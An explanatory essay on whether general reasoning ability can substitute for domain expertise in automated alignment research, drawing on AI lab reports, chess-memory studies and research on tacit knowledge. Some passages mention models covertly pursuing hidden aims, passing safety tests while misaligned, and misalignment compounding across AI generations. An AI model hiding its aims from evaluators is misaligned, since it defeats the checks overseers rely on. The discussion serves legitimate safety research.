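# Can General Reasoning Ability Replace Domain Expertise in Automated Alignment Research?

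## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. Until a few years ago, people did all of it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hope to hand much of it to the systems themselves, which have broad abilities but no career experience in the field. Two results that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on the same day in August 2026 give opposite impressions of how well this might go. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents raised models' scores on safety tests further than experienced researchers' ideas did. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton found that most current models do little better than chance at telling which of two research proposals experienced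 safety researchers prefer.

This contrast raises an older question about how much people's skilled work depends on general ability and how much on what they have learned in one field. *General reasoning ability* is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields. Psychologists measure it in people with intelligence tests, and AI developers infer it from a model's performance across many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *Domain expertise* is the knowledge and skill that someone acquires by working in one field. Some of it is in papers and textbooks. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which people pass on by working together and do not, or cannot, write down.

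*Research taste* is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, describes it as an intuition that leads towards productive lines of inquiry. This is a higher standard, because an idea can work and still be useless. Much of the disagreement about automating alignment research is about whether taste is part of general ability or of expertise, which is an open question. A clever outsider may be able to reason their way to a good choice of experiment, or choosing well may take years of watching one's own hunches fail.

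### What alignment research consists of

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates two kinds of research. *Empirical alignment research* is the design and running of experiments on AI systems, for a given idea of what to aim for. An example is training a small model with a new method meant to stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes, and then measuring how often it still agrees. *Conceptual alignment research* works out by argument what to aim for, what to measure and what results mean. Deception is a good example. Before anyone can say that a model deceived a user, someone has to settle what it would mean for the model to believe one thing and assert another, and no experiment settles that alone. (Cotton-Barratt's third type is engineering, the work of making one particular system behave better.)

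Benchmark design is hard to classify as either conceptual or empirical. Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual, though he grants that researchers today do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. He classifies it this way because it is easy to imagine AI agents taking over all of empirical research except this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), instead calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods can show whether it is right. A theoretical idea that makes a testable prediction therefore counts as conceptual for Cotton-Barratt but not for Carlsmith. Cotton-Barratt's definition is easier to apply, since one can usually tell what a piece of work is for before knowing whether anyone will manage to test it.

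AI systems have taken over the two kinds of work at very different rates. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that over the course of 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard procedures mostly by itself, and do most of the reading of model transcripts. He added that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on research. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, nonetheless identifies such decisions as the main bottleneck, specifically turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Both can be right, because choosing a direction may take an afternoon but determine what experiments are run for months.

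### Why developers want to automate it

The goal of automating alignment research is several years old. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, said the aim was to offload as many alignment tasks as possible to an automated system. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (November 2026), the pseudonymous frmsaul described using AI to speed up safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy.

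One motive for automating alignment research is speed. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and Carlsmith argues that if this makes AI progress much faster while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, they will run out of time. Another motive is that there are already too few researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), say that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is time taken from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. Their answer is the *automated alignment researcher* (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little or no human help.

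Some also argue that automation makes the whole problem easier. The hard case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Leike argues that developers may not have to align such a system themselves. It would be enough to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, and let it take on the rest. Carlsmith reasons that building an aligned AI researcher of top human standard is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, and would then have its help with the remaining work. If they could not, they might still be able to build the researcher, and might then succeed with its help. But the argument requires the AI researcher to be as good as the best people at all of the work, including whatever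 part of it depends on expertise.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how such a plan might work. Developers build agents that can do empirical work, and confirm that the agents are not covertly pursuing their own aims. They use these agents to gather evidence about the safety of the next generation, and automate more of the research with each generation. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people give them the main responsibility for the research. This last step is the *handover*. Carlsmith reserves his term "hand-off" for a more complete transfer, after which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

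### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether an agent can take over a task depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell it has done it well. Bowkis and colleagues, building on work by Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy.

A *crisp task* is one whose success people can check and experts agree on. Raising a model's score on a fixed test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) is crisp, because anyone can read off the score. Crisp tasks allow *hill-climbing*, which means trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score. Judging whether the score is a good measure of safety is a separate task, which is not crisp.

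A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks cause little trouble in practice, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply flatters the user. Few people could write down the rule they apply, and they will disagree about borderline replies, but they judge most cases well enough for a developer to train a model on their judgments.

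A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. The central example in Bowkis and colleagues' paper is the overall verdict on whether a new model is safe. Researchers cannot release the model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal. They must also combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each support the view that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten will be wrong once in ten billion times. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, and the one-in-ten chance is the chance that this assumption is false, they will all be wrong one time in ten. A reviewer who checks every paper carefully but misses the shared assumption will be far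 too confident that the model is safe. Training an agent on such reviewers' approval would pass the mistake on to the agent.

This scale only partly matches the division into empirical and conceptual work. Choosing the next experiment is a fuzzy task in empirical research, and checking a proof about a formal definition is a crisp task in conceptual research. A task that looks crisp can also contain fuzzy ones. For example, automated red-teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, may look crisp, but a person or an AI system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the tested model did.

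### Three meanings of "substitute"

When people say that general ability could substitute for expertise, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean *doing without expertise*, meaning that a capable generalist does the work as well as a specialist while knowing little of what the specialist knows. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to test on AI, because agents rarely start without that knowledge. For example, the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues worked from a survey of the published literature, so their scores do not show that the field's knowledge was unnecessary.

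They may mean *acquiring expertise much faster*. In this sense, a model still needs a specialist's knowledge and judgement, but general ability helps it acquire them sooner. Leike's suggestion that developers could train models on data made specially to teach research taste is close to this. If that worked, the model would have expertise without having had a research career.

Or they may mean *replacing good choices by trying far more options*. Leike also suggests letting models try many things, including many that better taste would have ruled out, and filtering the findings afterwards. Anthropic likewise raises the possibility that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of an expert's ideas works, against one in a hundred of an agent's. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the expert needs 11 attempts and the agent 230.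 If attempts take little time and compute, the agent's poor judgement hardly matters. But suppose also that the test for success wrongly passes one bad idea in twenty. The expert's 11 attempts will then yield about two real successes and, more often than not, no false ones, while the agent's 230 will yield about two real successes and eleven false ones. Volume can replace taste only where the check on results is very reliable, and Anthropic accordingly expects the bottleneck to move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

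The following sections cover these three claims separately, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, winning by running thousands of trials does not show that an agent has good judgement. Even if it does have good judgement, it may have learned it from the experts it is supposed to replace.

### A language model is not a human newcomer

Research on human experts is relevant to this question, but its findings do not carry over directly to language models. A gifted graduate student enters a field with almost none of its literature, practice, supervision, or informal laboratory knowledge, and acquires them together over several years, which makes it difficult to tell which of them helped. A language model can have one without the others. Developers train it on an enormous amount of public text, which includes most of what alignment researchers had published by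 the time of its training. If a psychologist finds that experts outperform beginners because they know more facts, that is no reason to expect a language model to do worse than the experts.

The model may lack practice, meaning the experience of taking many projects from a vague idea to a result and learning from how they turned out. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every round of work began as a fresh session, with a file of the agent's own notes on what it had tried. Such notes preserve facts, but they probably do not preserve what a researcher gains from a year of failures. The model may also lack feedback. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of the kind of work developers want and few experts who could grade a model's attempts.

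A model may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for covert scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the file name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Hardly any papers warn against it, presumably because their authors don't need the warning. We cannot learn from the literature how much knowledge of this kind alignment research contains, or how much of it a model could work out for itself.

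A test result that shows competence in a person can also be weaker evidence of competence in a model. According to Leike, Claude models have passed the Anthropic alignment team's research brainstorming interview since Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025. An employer can learn a lot about a human applicant from such an interview, because people who have the skills it tests tend to have others that it doesn't test. Leike remarked in the 2023 interview that AI systems have a different profile of skills from people. The near-chance results that Baig and colleagues obtained from much newer models suggest that, in AI, the ability to come up with plausible research ideas can be quite separate from the ability to judge them as experts do.

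### Three views

There are three broad positions on whether the missing parts matter. The first is that general ability is enough, because a sufficiently capable reasoner can look up or work out whatever a specialist knows, with little or no apprenticeship. The second is that good judgement in a field comes from long work inside it, which neither cleverness nor reading can replace. The third is that the answer depends on whether the work gives reliable feedback, since capable agents can learn almost any task with such feedback, but neither intelligence nor long experience guarantees good judgement without it.

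## The case that general ability is enough

People who hold this view argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would learn what it needed very quickly, that it already knows most of it from training, or that it could make up for the rest by thinking longer and trying more things. They rarely claim that an alignment researcher can manage without knowledge. Some add that research advances mostly by small steps that need little special judgement. Each argument has its own assumptions, so refuting one does not refute the others.

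### Ability as the speed of learning

The idea that general ability sets the rate at which people acquire expertise goes back to the psychologist Raymond Cattell. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* (2021) recounts that he proposed two general factors of intelligence at a conference in 1941. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems. Cattell called it "directable to almost any problem" (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Raymond Cattell*). *Crystallised intelligence* is the ability to use what one has already learned. His *investment theory* holds that people develop crystallised intelligence by applying fluid intelligence to learning. At school, most pupils study the same curriculum. After that, according to *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* (2022), what people know depends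 on the studies, jobs and pastimes they choose. On this account, an expert is someone who has applied general ability to one field for a long time.

Learning quickly may make up for having spent less time in a field. Someone who learns two and a half times as fast as a colleague needs four years to learn what takes the colleague ten. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), a study of people learning Python, the fastest participant learned two and a half times as fast as the slowest. The faster learners also wrote more accurate programs, so they were not just skimming.

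Habryka makes a similar claim in *There are only four skills* (2026), based on his experience running Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. Its staff may write software one week and repair a toilet the next, and a company rule says people should not delegate a task they cannot do themselves, so he has watched many people learn unfamiliar work. He concludes that "smart people can learn almost anything", and that general intelligence explains most of the variation in performance across tasks, with conscientiousness second. After allowing for those two traits, he sees little difference between people with four years in an industry and people with twenty.

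He sorts skills into design, technical, management and physical groups. He thinks someone who is good at one task in a group can reach expert level at any other task in that group within six months, but that moving to a new group can take a year or more. He counts research as mostly design, because he thinks good research consists largely of finding new concepts for a subject. If he is right, a good writer or software architect who learns the technical prerequisites already has much of what people call research taste.

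This is a practitioner's observation, and Habryka presents the theory half-jokingly. He reports no measurements of intelligence or performance, and he mostly saw people he had chosen to work with, doing work Lightcone needed. Four years is also a long time to learn a job, so experience could still matter a lot early on.

The argument is stronger for AI because developers can run many copies of a model at once. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year takes ten years to accumulate 20,000 hours, while a thousand copies running day and night would accumulate as many in less than a day. But a thousand beginners with 20 hours' experience each do not amount to one expert, so the copies would need a way to pool what they learn, and written notes may be a poor one. They would also need feedback that corrects their mistakes, because learning quickly helps little without it.

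### How AI could exceed experts at their own skills

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala draws on research by the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson to break expertise into two main abilities. He asks whether AI could be better than humans at each.

One ability experts rely on is *pattern recognition*. An experienced firefighter recognises a type of fire and knows at once what to expect and what to do. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire felt wrong to him. It was too hot and too quiet, and it barely reacted to water. The fire was in a basement he did not know about, and the floor collapsed just after the crew left. The other is *mental simulation*, working out how a situation came about or how a plan would unfold. Experts use it when they do not recognise what they see.

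Klein estimated that people can usually simulate only about three causal factors and six steps in their heads, and suspected that limited working memory was the reason. Sotala argues that an AI system with a larger working memory could track many more factors and keep its model explicit enough to correct when a prediction failed.

Sotala's evidence that this would work comes from the *superforecasters*, the best performers in a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They had no particular expertise in most of the questions, yet their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He read up on how long traces survive, listed the ways polonium could have got into the body, including later tampering, and looked into what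 each would have required. Sotala suggests that an AI system could give each such possibility to a separate process and combine the findings. He also cites a report that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. This evidence is weaker because, as he notes, it comes from one newspaper column that relied on an unnamed participant.

Sotala points out that machine learning already finds patterns that experts would never have suspected. He adds that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. More capable AI might find reliable cues in subjects where human experts now do little better than beginners. If this applies to choosing experiments, an experiment's success could be predictable even though alignment researchers disagree about it.

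He also sees no reason why the benefits of intelligence should stop at the human level. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit human intelligence, but they don't affect how useful more intelligence would be. Within the human range, more intelligence keeps helping even at the top. In a 50-year study of exceptionally talented people, 3% of the top quarter later had tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. But the people who got tenure had also spent years in their fields, so these figures show that ability helps people become experts, not that it can replace expertise.

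Sotala claims only that the advantage is possible, and he calls its size unclear. His claim depends on an AI system being able to get the right patterns. The accuracy of a simulation with a thousand variables is limited by how well the system knows how each one behaves.

### Most of the knowledge is in print

A model that has read everything a field has published has covered material that would take a newcomer years to learn, and it lacks only the knowledge that nobody wrote down. Alignment research looks like a favourable case because the field is young and its researchers post many of their ideas and disagreements on public forums.

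Reading can also provide a kind of practice. Some critics say that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time, but Sotala answers that people can also get feedback from written records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up, and work out what they missed. A model could do something similar with research papers by reading how an experiment was set up, predicting the result, and then checking it.

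AI systems have become good at reproducing published results. In the CORE-Bench test, a system has to use a paper's code and data to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But systems taking the test don't have to produce the code or data, or decide whether the experiment is worth doing.

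The argument assumes that the knowledge a field hasn't written down is unimportant, or that a model can reconstruct it. But even a small amount of unwritten knowledge could matter a great deal. Suppose a field's literature describes forty ways to test a model for dishonesty, and its researchers know from experience which three to trust. Nearly all of the field's knowledge is written down, but a newcomer who knows only the literature will probably choose a bad test.

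### Thinking longer and trying more

An expert can often make a good first guess, but someone who can't can try many options and keep what works. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-ups depend on how much the starting code can be improved, but the models and the researcher face the same task.

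Patient testing can also replace a hunch about what has gone wrong. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. Such work is also cheap. Wen and colleagues' agents worked on an alignment problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" also supports relying on general ability. Sutton, a computer scientist, argues that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods that encode human knowledge.

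Thinking longer is a less certain substitute for expertise. Klein found that carefully weighing every option is typical of novices, who often do badly because they don't know which considerations matter. The superforecasters did better, partly because they were good at finding out what mattered.

Both forms of the argument assume that a good option is among those considered and that the agent can recognize it. If the agent relies on trials, each attempt must also use few resources. Speeding up code meets all these conditions. Developing a method to detect hidden aims in a model may not, because nobody may be able to tell a method that works from one that only appears to.

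### Progress by small steps

Anthropic argues that sudden insight plays only a small part in AI progress. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", work that Claude does well. On this view, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments people can run and how soon they get the results.

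AI could speed up research even without acquiring taste. Anthropic supposes that people could spend most of their time setting direction, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. If that share is 5% and AI did everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about seven times as fast. If AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times as fast, limited only by how quickly people made decisions.

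Anthropic also suggests, more boldly, that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that systems lack at first and later acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once could not do, and cites early signs that its models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session.

Applying this to alignment assumes that alignment research resembles the rest of AI development. When something breaks as engineers scale up a model, they can often see it because a training run crashes or a score falls. But an alignment failure may not lower any score, since a model that hides its aims could pass the same tests as an aligned one. The bolder reading also assumes that taste will improve as other skills have. Anthropic says that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, but taste is one of the hardest to measure.

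### Objections and replies

Intelligence may not speed up every kind of learning. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that initial fluid intelligence did not significantly predict growth in crystallised intelligence. The wider evidence is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* (2022) cites large studies and meta-analyses that link fluid intelligence to pupils' progress. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) describes a rival theory in which different abilities help one another grow.

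Skills that people pick up without noticing may be a bigger problem for this view. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments in which people differed consistently in working memory but not in how fast they learned such a skill. Research judgement is very different from a perceptual-motor skill, but if people acquire it in a similar way, a brilliant newcomer will develop it no faster than anyone else.

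One reply is that an AI system need not learn more from each example if it can study far more of them. Sotala points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after studying human games and playing against itself. But he grants that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which is not true of most subjects. Playing against itself cannot teach an AI system which safety tests to trust.

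The claim that most knowledge is in print has a different problem. A mechanical engineer who commented on Habryka's post wrote that real work is full of pitfalls that few people document, and that experts solve problems a newcomer "wouldn't even recognize as existing". A model that fails to identify a problem cannot look up the solution. One reply is that an agent able to run its own experiments can discover many pitfalls by making mistakes. Researchers who work through AI tools also leave records that no paper would contain. Anthropic, for example, has transcripts of sessions in which its researchers took a wrong approach and later corrected it. A model could learn a good deal about judgement from such records if they show why the approach was wrong.

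Another commenter, who had founded a sensor company, objected to relying on trial and error. He wrote that real experts quickly reject paths that less experienced people spend years on, and that the experts are wrong perhaps 1% of the time. Asking one question about market requirements at the start would have saved his company two years and a few million dollars. The reply is that AI makes it cheap to check the rejected paths. At $22.50 an hour, ten hours of agent work on each of a hundred rejected paths would cost $22,500, and might find the one that the experts had wrongly dismissed. This does not help with ideas that need a full-scale training run to test, because nobody can afford a hundred such runs.

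Anthropic raises the main objection to its own argument about small steps, which is that choosing which problems to work on may matter most. It accepts that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more computing power and data, and that AI might then need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer to acquire it. It thinks this unlikely, because it has not yet seen any of the trends it measures level off, and it expects AI to speed up research in any case. It is much less confident about alignment, and calls the outcome there "something we are least certain about". If AI systems came to build their own successors, Anthropic writes, they might have enough taste to find solutions that people have missed, or the occasional misalignment of today's models might compound from one generation to the next.

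## The case that expertise has to be built up in the field

People who hold this view accept that general reasoning ability helps. They claim that good judgement in a field depends on a large store of patterns learned from particular cases, which a newcomer cannot get by reasoning or reading alone. Psychologists have looked for such patterns mostly in chess players. The best-known evidence on the limits of reading comes from physicists who tried to copy one another's equipment.

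### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think, and found their methods broadly similar. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer. But they quickly found good moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. He also found that masters, unlike weaker players, could see a position for five seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back in place.

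Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each sat at an empty board beside a second board hidden by a partition. The experimenters removed the partition for five seconds, then had the player rebuild the position from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games between strong players and had 24 to 26 pieces. The experimenters made others by scattering the pieces of a real position at random.

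On the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. If the master simply had a better general memory, he should have placed more pieces than the others on the random boards too.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they call *chunks*. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but one item can be a label for a whole group stored in long-term memory. Someone who remembers five groups of four pieces can therefore replace twenty pieces instead of five. In a follow-up with nine positions from published games, the master recognised four within a second, but he replaced 79% of the pieces in the other five and 83% in those four, so he was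 not just recalling old games.

Chase and Simon timed the pauses between placing one piece and the next to find where one chunk ended and another began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand on adjacent squares, or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by longer pauses had such links about as often as chance would predict. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a king behind its usual defences.

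The master's chunks were larger, as the theory predicted, but he also recalled more of them, nearly eight per position compared with the beginner's five. The theory had predicted that all three players would recall the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into bigger structures, or fill gaps from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

*Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* explains that, in chunking theory, remembering positions helps players play well because some chunks include useful information, such as which moves tend to be good in that kind of position. It also describes an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. These players did better at both recall and problem-solving when a position came from an opening they played, by about one standard deviation in skill, so a grandmaster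 outside her own openings would play only like a master. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the experiment compares the same people on familiar and unfamiliar positions, so differences in general ability cannot explain the result.

### Corrections to the chess result

Chess experts keep a small advantage even on random positions, contrary to what textbooks long repeated. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest. The exception was the original 1973 study, which had three players. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one.

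The correction supports chunking, because a shuffled board still contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Gobet and Simon rejected the idea that masters just have better memories, because masters do no better than other people on memory tests unrelated to chess. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found the same small advantage in other fields, including music and programming. Experts beat novices on random material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for weak results that probably went unpublished.

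Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess skill these patterns explain. Dennis Holding argued that search, or working out what would follow from each move, matters more. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that his theory lacks key mechanisms, which pattern recognition could supply. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) tested 25 rated players and 25 non-players. Higher-rated players recalled larger chunks than lower-rated ones, but Gong and colleagues leave open how such memories could produce large differences in playing strength.

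The chess research therefore gives good evidence that experts have a store of patterns that novices lack, and weaker evidence that this store is what makes them good. Simon and Chase estimated that people need about ten years of intense practice, but the research offers little evidence about how fast a different kind of learner could build such a store.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

If patterns were all in print, a language model would already have most of them. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which reading was not enough. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that were building one and at the five North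 American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one.

Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A laser's circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how long the connecting lead should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead too long, so its inductance (opposition to changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

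Part of expertise is knowing which details can be ignored, and even the laboratories that had working lasers did not fully know why they worked. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not. Another had filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

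Rivalry caused some of the difficulty. Scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When he told laboratories about useful progress elsewhere in Britain, they did not contact one another. Trial and error can also sometimes recover what nobody wrote down. Collins accepts that a laboratory working from print might, in principle, reinvent the device, and a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

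A later result took far longer to reproduce. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurements until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group in Glasgow that tried 20 ways of suspending one crystal without success. The group succeeded only after its members had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had twice come to work with them for a week. They had kept going through months of failure because working beside him had convinced them that the result was real. That kind of judgment is close to research taste, since researchers need to know which surprising results to believe in order to know which ones are worth months of effort.

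Collins uses the sapphire case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds. They differ in how easily an AI system could learn them from logs of researchers' computer work. The last column below applies his categories to such logs.

| Kind of knowledge | Why papers lack it | Would full research logs contain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | Researchers hold back tricks, or journals lack space | Yes |
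| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear | Mostly, because logs include settings that nobody thought to mention |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | In part |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it matters | Often, but the learner must still work out that it matters |
| Uncognised | Nobody knows how they do it, as with speaking grammatically | Only its results |

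Logs also leave out judgments of taste, because a researcher who thinks of an experiment and sees within seconds that it is hopeless moves on without recording the idea.

### Taste as a product of experiments

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and research on LessWrong, gives a more explicit account of where taste comes from. He treats research as exploration, or trying things to find out what happens. Its speed depends on how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. Taste is a set of rules of thumb for choosing well, which includes coming up with experiments, improving them and picking among them. People learn these rules by seeing how experiments turn out, or second-hand from textbooks and colleagues.

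Sourbut thinks open-mindedness and planning for surprise are useful in every field, and that some people acquire research taste faster than others. But nobody is born with a feel for which experiments on a new material will be informative. He says researchers who contribute to a second field almost always get to know it in some depth first.

On this account, an AI system could come to choose better experiments in three ways. It could observe many more experiments than any person has, learn more from each one, or start with weak taste and make up for it by thinking for a very long time.

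Sourbut tentatively expects the returns to long thinking to fall off sharply until the thinker gets new feedback from the world, because planning has to start from some sense of what makes a proposal good. More thought can remove mistakes in reasoning, but it cannot supply facts that the thinker never had. Suppose a researcher is guessing how useful an experiment will be, and haste and inexperience each add 1 to the average squared error of the guess. If the part due to haste is inversely proportional to the time spent thinking, ten times as much thought cuts the total error from 2 to 1.1, and a hundred times as much cuts it to 1.01. More thought can never bring the error below 1, while watching a few similar experiments might reduce it quickly.

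De Groot's comparison of Euwe with the amateur fits this argument well, though a program can also get far in chess or Go by calculation alone. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a training method will make a model more honest has to run the experiment.

Sourbut also argues that taste loses value over time. As a field moves on, its questions become less like the ones that taught researchers their rules of thumb. If a third of the remaining rules stopped working each year, fewer than a third would still work after three years. He expects taste to lose value quickly in AI. A model that absorbed every textbook, log and expert interview would therefore get a one-time boost, but would then have to keep learning from new experiments, as people do. He is unsure how large the boost would be.

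### A gamer's version of the argument

*The Limits of Intelligence and Me*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same case from personal experience. The writer was usually the cleverest child in the room, reached a national mathematics competition, and expected intelligence alone to be enough for any mental task. Then he played the strategy game StarCraft online and lost almost every match. His opponents had played far more, and he had drawn conclusions from a guess about the designers' philosophy without testing them. He concluded that when "untrained brilliance goes up against domain expertise, domain expertise will generally win".

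The essay claims that experience counts for more than extra intelligence only above the minimum intelligence a field requires. Its argument is also limited to differences between people, and the writer allows that a superintelligence might beat any human expert without acquiring any particular expertise.

One person's losses at a video game are weak evidence, and the story partly supports the other side. The writer says that an online guide would probably have corrected his false assumptions, so some of the knowledge he lacked was already written down. A commenter brought up Jeremy Howard, who had won several data-prediction contests and told specialists that their decades of knowledge were worse than useless. The two stories are compatible because Howard's generic methods learned from each contest's data, whereas the StarCraft player tried to rely on reasoning.

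### How quickly AI could build up expertise

Most people who expect AI systems to overtake human researchers can accept all of this and reply that AI will accumulate experience much faster. The LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* drew responses from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. One response was that taste is "relatively domain-general", though expertise helps. Another was that AI systems that need less data than people to learn would quickly pick up whatever knowledge a new task required. The team acknowledged that they had not justified this last step thoroughly.

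The laboratories Collins studied give some support to the idea that expertise could accumulate quickly. Rivalry kept the British universities from sharing what they knew, which in one case wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Copies of one model working for one company would not have that reason to keep secrets from each other. Several laboratories learned to build the laser because an experienced person moved there. A developer can copy an experienced model as often as it likes, provided the experience changed the model itself or was recorded in usable notes.

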